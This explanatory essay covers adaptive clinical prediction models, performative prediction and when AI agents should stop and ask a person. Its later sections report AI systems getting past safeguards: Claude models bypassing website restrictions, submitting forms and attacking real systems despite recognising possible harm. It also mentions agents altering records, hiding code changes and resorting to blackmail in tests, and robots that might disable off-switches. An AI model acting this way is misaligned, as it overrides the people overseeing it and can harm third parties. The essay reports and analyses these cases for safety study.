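Davis and colleagues used this rule for their models of complications after surgery. The thresholds were 3.8% for death, 8.8% for readmission and 3.7% for pneumonia, which imply that a missed case is about 25, 10 and 26 times as bad as a false alarm, respectively. Taken literally, these ratios make a missed pneumonia about as bad as a missed death, unless a false alarm about death is far worse than one about pneumonia. The thresholds were reasonable for comparing models, but a hospital that copied them would also adopt these value judgments.

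Even with a fixed threshold, updating a model can change the share of cases it catches. Readmissions in the data fell from 9.3% of operations in 2013 to 7.3% in 2023. Updating the readmission model restored its accuracy and calibration but lowered its sensitivity below the original 69%. If the updated risks were right, the threshold still implied that missing a readmission was about ten times as bad as a false alarm. But the updated model would catch too few readmissions for a hospital that had chosen the original to catch about 70% of them.

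### Whose performance triggers an update

The study by Davis and colleagues mainly examined differences between groups, using data on 1,739,666 operations at US Department of Veterans Affairs facilities from 2013 to 2023. The researchers trained models on the first year and followed them for the next ten years, with and without updates. A detector triggered an update when calibration across all patients got worse, and a statistical test then determined the size of the update. The death model was updated twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times.

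About 91% of the operations were on men, so the overall figure mostly reflected how well the models worked for them. If an update lowers the average error by 1 point for men and raises it by 5 points for women, the overall average error still falls by about half a point.

The updates affected the gaps between groups in different ways:

| Model | Gap | Without updates | With updates |
|---|---|---|---|
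| Readmission | Accuracy, women and men | Widened | Returned to near its original size |
| Death | Accuracy, women and men | Widened | Widened less |
| Pneumonia | Accuracy, women and men | Widened | Widened about as much |
| Pneumonia | Accuracy, Black and White patients | Widened | Still widened, though both groups gained |
| Pneumonia | Calibration, women and men | Narrowed | Stayed stable, and ended larger than without updates |

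Most of the gaps in the table widened without any update, so freezing the models would not have kept them fair. The gap in the last row narrowed because calibration got worse for men while staying about the same for women. The updates mostly repaired the damage for men, so a hospital that looked only at the gap would have preferred the frozen model, even though it served men worse and women no better.

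The choice of measure also affects which group seems disadvantaged. At the start, the readmission model's accuracy was 9.6 percentage points higher for women than for men, but the share of readmissions it caught was 13.8 points lower for women. Women were readmitted less often, so predicting "no readmission" for them was usually correct.

Davis and colleagues' results show that an update triggered by overall calibration can leave a group's problem in place even though overall calibration looks good again. They don't show that updating usually harms smaller groups. Davis and colleagues call the study exploratory. They tested many trends without correcting for the number of tests, and they judged some of the patterns by eye.

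### Predictions that change what they predict

The data a system adapts to may reflect its own influence. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic et al., 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts a customer is likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Altered sepsis records are another example, but here the concern is which behaviour an update rewards.

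In the performative prediction framework, a model influences the data it is meant to predict because people act on its predictions. A model is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower error on the data that results from its use, so retraining on that data would leave it unchanged. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower error when each is measured on the data that results from its own use.

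The main illustration is a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. Suppose red coins land heads 70% of the time and blue coins 30% when the model predicts 50% for both. For every 10 points the prediction moves away from 50%, the true chance of heads moves 2 points in the same direction. If the model predicts 70% for red coins, the true chance becomes 74%. Retraining raises the prediction to 74%, which raises the true chance to 74.8%. With further retraining, the two converge at 75%, where the model is stable.

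The optimal model gives red coins an 83% chance of landing heads, although only about 77% of them then do. Its average squared error is still lower than the stable model's (0.183 versus 0.188) because the exaggeration makes the coins more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. If the coins were borrowers, the most accurate model would overstate the danger of lending to risky customers and cause more of them to default.

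Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining reaches a stable model if the error function has a suitable shape and small changes to the model change the data only slightly. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) notes that retraining can fail to settle if any one of these assumptions is dropped.

The earlier example of 100 patients whose alerts prevented sepsis does not meet the condition on small changes, because the recorded sepsis rate changes abruptly when the prediction crosses the alert threshold. No prediction matches the outcome it produces, so a model retrained only on the latest patients keeps changing its predictions.

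*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that retraining on the whole history and picking at random among the resulting versions avoids this problem, whatever effect the model has on the data. In the sepsis example, though, retraining on all outcomes since deployment made the predictions steadier but still led to more sepsis than leaving the model alone. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, concludes more generally that it is always possible to predict social events accurately, even when predictions influence them, but that the accurate predictions are often undesirable.

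Some methods of selecting updates can find ways to make people more predictable, though ordinary retraining doesn't search for them. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a news site that measures its recommender by how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can improve by learning what its readers like, or by changing its readership so that clicks are easier to predict.

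Two simple tests let a learner improve its later results by changing its environment. In one, the learner had to predict two random quantities whose average was zero. Predicting more than 0.5 for one of them was a mistake, but it made the other easier to predict from then on. Ordinary learning algorithms nearly always ignored this. Many learners exploited it under population-based training, which runs many copies of a learner and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Only the method of selection had changed, not the objective.

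They then simulated the news site, where showing an article increased a reader's interest in similar ones and readers who disliked the articles used the site less. Population-based training raised accuracy faster but changed the readers more. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left. The researchers had built these effects into the simulation, so it shows how a selection method can exploit them but doesn't measure how large they are on real sites.

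A vendor would be selecting in a similar way if it ran several versions of a sepsis model in live use and kept the ones with the best measured accuracy. If a version's alerts prompted antibiotic orders that added sepsis cases to the record, that version could score higher without detecting sepsis any better.

Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by rotating learners between copies of the environment, so that no learner benefited from the changes it had caused. This worked in the simple tests but not on the simulated news site. They also point out that influence on the data can be desirable, as when a collision warning prevents the crash it predicted. Performance metrics specify what a system should achieve but not how, which matters even more for systems that take actions themselves.

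### Objections to models that vary over time and between sites

Hatherley and Sparrow argue in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* that debates about adaptive models have focused on change over time and neglected differences between sites. Copies of one model that learn from different hospitals' data diverge, and the same patient could eventually get different predictions at two hospitals.

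One of their objections is that doctors can't learn to interpret a model that keeps changing. They acknowledge a good reply, which is that doctors already move between hospitals with different equipment and keep up with new treatments through continuing education. They answer that an adaptive model may change faster than doctors can follow.

Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, describes a related problem called "update opacity", in which experts can't work out why the current version of a model gives a different output from the previous one for the same input. Human advisers also change their minds, and clinical guidelines change without every doctor knowing why. Hatherley argues that software still warrants a different standard because people can ask a colleague for her reasons, a small change in training data can alter a model's outputs dramatically, and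 one model may affect millions of decisions.

The reply is convincing for a large retrained network but much less so for an intercept update, because a doctor who knows that the update multiplied everyone's odds by 0.4 understands exactly why a prediction changed.

A second objection concerns consent. *Should the Use of Adaptive Machine Learning Systems in Medicine be Classified as Research?* (Sparrow, Hatherley and colleagues, 2024) argues that a system that learns from its patients is conducting research on them. This learning is essentially the same process as the original training, and a patient would usually get the same benefit from a version that didn't learn from her data. Manufacturers also gain when more people use the product, so they have a reason to encourage its use on patients who don't need it. If the learning is research, an ethics board should review it, and patients may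 have to give consent.

Hospitals could reply that they routinely use patient data to improve their services without calling it research. Sparrow and colleagues answer that quality improvement is meant to bring immediate benefits in one place, while most adaptive systems are meant to produce general knowledge that will help other patients. They make an exception for devices that learn only to help the person using them, such as an implant that predicts one patient's seizures. They also accept that quality improvement is a more plausible description when a system learns from one hospital's patients to improve their care. Their argument therefore applies more strongly to a product that pools data from many hospitals than to local recalibration.

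The third objection is about fairness between sites, since one hospital's copy may keep improving while another's stagnates or develops its own bias. Hatherley and Sparrow describe how federated learning could prevent this by having all copies learn from the same pool of data while the records stay at each hospital. But they also give arguments against it. A single model for everyone can work best for the largest group or be mediocre for all, whereas local learning can help minorities who were rare in the original data. With pooling, some patients may even contribute data to an update that makes care worse for people like them.

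However, a model trained on local patients may not suit patients from elsewhere. *Doctors' perception on the ethical use of AI-enabled clinical decision support systems* presented 30 doctors in Singapore with a case in which a tool trained on local patients recommends antibiotics for a tourist from South India. The tool might recommend the wrong drug if the patient's infection was uncommon in Singapore. Fourteen of the doctors recognised the problem only after the interviewer asked about the source of the data, and six didn't address it at all.

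*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* argues that the fairness of the final decision matters morally, rather than the fairness of the model's output. On this view, a model that works better for a disadvantaged group can be acceptable if doctors using it make fair decisions. The Singapore interviews suggest that doctors can't be relied on to correct for the difference in performance unless someone tells them whose data the model was trained on.

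### Making each choice visible and reversible

Hatherley suggests that developers issue an "update card" with each new version, listing changes in its performance, training data, limitations and biases. A card could also record the choices discussed above, alongside a check that doesn't use the update's own criterion:

| Choice | What to record | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate objective | The quantity optimised, and the distance from the original model | Accuracy on a small sample of newly labelled cases |
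| Outcome definition | The exact definition and the number of cases it finds | The same predictions scored on a second definition |
| Error trade-off | The threshold and the number of false alarms a miss is worth | Outcomes of patients just below the cut-off |
| Whose performance counts | Results and number of outcomes for each group | A limit on how much any group may lose |
| Behaviour the system induces | Who triggered an alert and how staff responded | Outcomes of similar patients without alerts |

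Such cards suit monthly updates better than continuous ones. Hatherley warns that nobody could maintain them for a system that changes every other day, and that they give doctors more to read. They also describe the model in general, so they can't explain why one patient's prediction changed. Software could try to explain why two versions differ on a particular case, but its explanations would be approximations, which might make doctors overconfident.

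A simpler measure is the compatibility score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. Suppose the old version was right on 900 of 1,000 cases and the new one is right on 930, including 870 of the original 900. Accuracy has risen by 3 percentage points and compatibility is about 97%, but the new version makes 30 errors where staff had learned to trust the old one. Requiring high compatibility would limit these errors. It would also fix another value in place by protecting only the patients the old version served well.

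To make a choice reversible, a hospital can store every version and keep running the original silently for comparison. To prevent choices from persisting just because nobody reconsidered them, it can also give each one, such as the outcome definition or the threshold rule, an expiry date, and stop automatic updates if nobody renews it by then.

Restoring an old version of a model does not undo its influence on people. On the simulated news site, the old recommender would return to a readership that had already narrowed to one type. When a system might change people's behaviour in this way, it is safer to limit its reach before it starts learning. Sparrow and colleagues suggest letting a few devices learn, with the protections that apply to research, then passing the results to the others.

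## When an agent should proceed and when it should stop and ask

An agent is a system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as steering a robot, running code or filling in forms. A new environment can make an agent's predictions wrong, as with any model. It can also make the goal wrong, because a goal written for one set of conditions may reward something harmful in another. A hospital can restore an old version of a sepsis model, but some of an agent's errors are permanent, such as sending a payment that nobody can take back. The agent can't learn to avoid these errors by trial and error.

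*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models an agent that optimises a surrogate objective in place of its designers' true preferences, because the designers can't write down everything they care about. The model assumes that, given those preferences, the surrogate is statistically independent of the environment the agent meets, so nobody has adjusted it for surprises in that environment.

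### A stated goal as evidence of intent

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward function, a rule that scores what the robot does, considering only dirt and grass. The robot then encounters lava when it is put to use. Her function gives lava an arbitrary score, so a robot that maximises its score may drive into the lava.

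Their solution is to treat the reward function as evidence of what Alice wants, and to interpret it in the environment she designed it for. They assume that she is more likely to choose a function if it leads to good behaviour there by her true standards:

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the resulting behaviour in training)

β measures how reliable a designer Alice is. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward. The training maps contained no lava, so a large penalty for lava and a large bonus for it would have produced the same behaviour. Alice's function is therefore no evidence of whether lava is good or bad, and the robot should remain uncertain about it.

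Uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot safe. Suppose reaching the target is worth 20 and each square of dirt costs 1. A short route crosses five squares of dirt and two of lava, and a long route crosses 12 squares of dirt. Three values for a lava square are equally likely:

| True value of a lava square | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −5 | 8 |
| −1 | 13 | 8 |
| +5 | 25 | 8 |
| Average | 11 | 8 |

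A robot that maximises the average takes the short route, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have it choose the route with the best worst case, which is the long one.

In the paper's simulations, this robot entered lava less often than one that took the reward function literally, even when it had no lava detector and received only 50 raw measurements for each square. Every method did worse when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as the target.

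Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the method avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, so the robot would also steer around a giant pot of gold. The method can infer the true reward only if the candidates include something close to it. It also requires knowing which environments the designer had in mind, and these are much harder to specify for a general-purpose language model than for a robot on a map. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be key. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops this idea by having the designer compare possible reward functions.

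### When the skill carries over but the goal does not

Alice left lava out of her reward function, but an agent can also learn the wrong goal from a reward that was correct throughout training. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues a goal that matched the intended goal only in training.

Langosco and colleagues showed this in 2022 by training an agent on a video game in which the coin was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still got past the obstacles but often ignored the coin and ran to the end. "Get the coin" and "reach the end" had earned the same reward in training, so the agent couldn't learn from the reward which one its designers meant.

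One of the lava experiments has a similar structure. Two sensors agreed about every square in training, but in the new environment one sensor's readings for lava matched grass and the other's matched the target. A robot that took its reward function literally could head for the lava. The robot that used inverse reward design accounted for the possibility that either sensor was the one that mattered, and went to a target on which both agreed.

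That solution requires a written reward function and a list of the features it might refer to, but a neural network's learned goal has neither. The agent may also show no uncertainty, since it is performing a familiar skill well. Continued training won't correct the learned goal while cases that distinguish it from the intended goal remain rare, which is another way lock-in can happen.

### The off-switch game

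Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when an agent would have a reason to let a person stop it. In their model, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to allow or block it. The robot tries to maximise value to that person, but it doesn't know what the action is worth to her.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4:

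| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 | −2 |
| Switch off | | 0 |
| Ask an overseer who is always right | 0.6 × 10 | 6 |
| Ask an overseer who is wrong 20% of the time | 0.8 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.4 × 20 | 3.2 |

These values don't account for the time the overseer spends on a review. The best alternative to asking is worth 0, so asking the fallible overseer is worthwhile if that time is worth less than 3.2.

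Asking helps because the overseer's decision is evidence of whether the action is good. If she decided by flipping a coin, asking would be worth −1, which is less than the value of switching off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by asking an overseer who always chooses correctly, and that it gains whenever it is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

The robot has less incentive to ask as it becomes more certain. If it is 95% sure that the action is worth +10, acting is worth 8.5 and asking the overseer who errs 20% of the time is worth 7.4, so the robot does better by acting without asking. Asking is better only if she errs less than about 9.5% of the time. Bypassing the overseer can be right, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

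But the calculation uses the robot's own confidence, which a new environment can make wrong. If the robot is 95% sure and the true probability is still 60%, it acts and averages −2, whereas asking would have averaged 3.2. In their simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, so making it less confident about everything isn't a good solution either. Extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise describes a fine balance between a robot that won't defer and one too inefficient to be useful.

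### What the game leaves out

The game assumes that the robot tries to maximise value for the person. An agent with a misgeneralised goal doesn't do this, so the proof doesn't show that it would wait. Language models also don't necessarily choose by calculating expected values, so the game better describes what a well-designed agent should do than what current agents will do.

The value of asking also depends on which mistakes the overseer makes. Suppose two overseers are each wrong 20% of the time. The first approves every good action but also half of the bad ones, and asking her is worth 2. The second blocks every bad action but also a third of the good ones, and asking her is worth 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a person who errs mainly when little is at stake, but in an unfamiliar environment a reviewer may not recognise the danger, so she could make her worst mistakes on the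 most harmful actions.

In the game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) lets the person send the robot a message and shows that she has no incentive to lie. Her honest message can still be wrong if she doesn't understand the new conditions.

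Whether an agent should ask first can depend on whether its action can be undone. With the original loss of 20, asking is better than acting at once. If the bad outcome can be repaired, so that the loss is only 3, acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 3 = 4.8. Asking the fallible overseer is then worth about 4.6, even without counting her time. An agent editing a file that has a backup should therefore usually proceed.

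### Learning when to ask

An agent that faces thousands of decisions can't ask about all of them. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied an agent that can ask a mentor a limited number of questions. The agent's payoff in each round is its chance of avoiding catastrophe, meaning an error nobody can repair. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round is the product of those payoffs.

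Small risks matter over many rounds because the chances of staying safe in each round multiply. An agent that is 99.9% safe in each round has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds without a catastrophe and less than a 1% chance of getting through 5,000. Ordinary learning methods try to reduce the average error, which isn't enough. An agent with a 1% risk per round has a low average risk, but over 10,000 rounds a catastrophe is almost certain.

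Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, an agent must either ask a mentor for help constantly or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's decision rule belongs to a class that an ordinary learning algorithm could learn, the agent can ask less and less often while its chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes the basic method. The agent follows its ordinary learning algorithm if the current situation is close to one it has already asked about. Otherwise, it asks a mentor. For example, an agent with permission to delete temporary files from one test folder could do the same in a similar folder without asking, but would ask before deleting a customer database.

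This rule depends heavily on how "close" is defined. If someone has connected the test folder to a live system, the folder may look the same as before, in which case the agent won't ask. Concept shift defeats this rule, as it does selective prediction. The agent can't discover the change from a good safety record either, because it observes only whether a catastrophe has happened, not how likely one was. Comparing the agent with the mentor also doesn't correct for the mentor's own mistakes.

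### Language models that guess

Many agents now run on language models, so it matters whether these models decline to answer when they don't know. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* that standard training and testing require models to answer every question, which leads to confident mistakes.

Luo and colleagues trained models to be more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. Their method, RLSR, has a model state its confidence in each answer, then ranks a batch of answers by confidence. Right answers earn a reward and wrong ones a penalty, and both are larger for more confident answers. In a batch of four, the sizes would be 0.25, 0.58, 1.08 and 2.08, so the penalty for an error in the most confident answer would be about eight times that for an error in the least confident.

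The table shows accuracy on the 10% of questions about which each version of a model with 7 billion parameters was most confident. Luo and colleagues trained it on questions that require combining several facts, then tested it on these and on six other sets, including mathematics and general knowledge:

| Training | Familiar kind of question | Other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 59.1% |
| Reward for correct answers | 45.5% | 52.6% |
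| Reward for correct answers and calibrated confidence | 53.5% | 53.5% |
| RLSR | 66.0% | 62.0% |

RLSR did best on both familiar and unfamiliar questions. The caution carried over to the unfamiliar ones, but RLSR's advantage over the untrained model fell from 20 percentage points to about three. Rewarding only correct answers made selection on unfamiliar questions worse than no training did.

*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) finds that the apparent benefit of training models to abstain comes largely from better answers, not from better decisions about when to abstain. Luo and colleagues partly address this concern by comparing confidence only on questions that all three trained models got right or all got wrong. On those questions, the RLSR model's average confidence was 0.89 when it was right and 0.52 when it was wrong, compared with 1.00 and 0.98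 for the model rewarded only for correct answers. The test used familiar questions, so it doesn't show what happens in new conditions.

Such a model can leave most of the work to people. In a test on medical exam questions, the trained models got 57% to 59% right when they answered everything. Luo and colleagues chose a confidence threshold to reach 75% accuracy and applied it to 1,273 new questions. The RLSR model answered 3% of them, or about 38, so people would have had to handle the other 97%. The model got 78.9% of its answers right, but with so few answers, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to 89%.

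*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) sets its threshold more carefully, using an upper limit on the error rate. SHIFT-JEV does the same, so both rely on labelled examples that represent future questions. RLSR also needs answers that software can check. Much of agents' work consists of open-ended tasks and long conversations, which Luo and colleagues say are outside RLSR's scope.

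### Agents that kept going

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four categories of unintended actions that its Claude models took on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In two categories, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping, for example to reach information that a site had put behind a barrier. In another, it submitted a form it should have left alone. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

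In the terms of the off-switch game, a restriction is an answer the overseer gave in advance, and an agent that works around it ignores that answer. However, the report collects failures, so it can't show how often Claude correctly stops at a restriction.

More serious incidents have occurred when an agent's instructions described the wrong environment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions said Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) traces the error to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner.

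In some of these cases, the models tried to stop the task, but recognising that something was wrong didn't reliably lead them to stop. Anthropic found that when researchers edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still carried out the attack. An alarm for distribution shift would not have been enough here, because the model also had to give the warning more weight than the task.

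Anthropic considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, because the models in the tests had instructions to attack computer systems and ran without the usual cybersecurity safeguards. It searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as severe, although an earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four incidents.

### Developers' rules on stopping

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models. The code bars them from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). It also requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*). Microsoft intends the code to guide model development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI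 models as safety concerns mount*), so nobody yet knows how well models trained on it will behave.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on judgement. It advises particular caution about destructive actions and says that the moment before such an action is usually when pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile. This fits the earlier calculation, in which the value of asking depended on whether anyone could repair the damage.

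Microsoft's rule has an advantage in unfamiliar conditions because the agent doesn't have to estimate its own reliability. An agent that is wrong but 95% sure it is right still has to stop at a restriction. But the agent will also abandon some harmless tasks, such as when an outdated setting blocks a file the user owns. The rule also doesn't help where there is no restriction, as when Alice's robot reaches the lava. There, the agent needs a rule like Anthropic's, and has to recognise that the next step could do permanent harm.

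A model trained on either kind of rule may not follow it in a new setting. On its Alignment Science blog, Anthropic reports substantial progress on its original tests of whether models would resort to blackmail, but agents in newly simulated settings still altered records and hid changes to code. A developer that tests a model only in the situations used in training could therefore overestimate how cautious the model is.

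Operators can enforce some pauses without relying on the model's judgement, for example by having the payment software require a person's approval. The requirement has to cover every route to the same result, because an agent that works around restrictions may find one the operator forgot. The reviewer's mistakes also affect how reliable the whole system is. *READY or Not* (2026) presents a method for deciding whether an agent is ready for use, which tests the reliability of the agent and its human review as a combined system.
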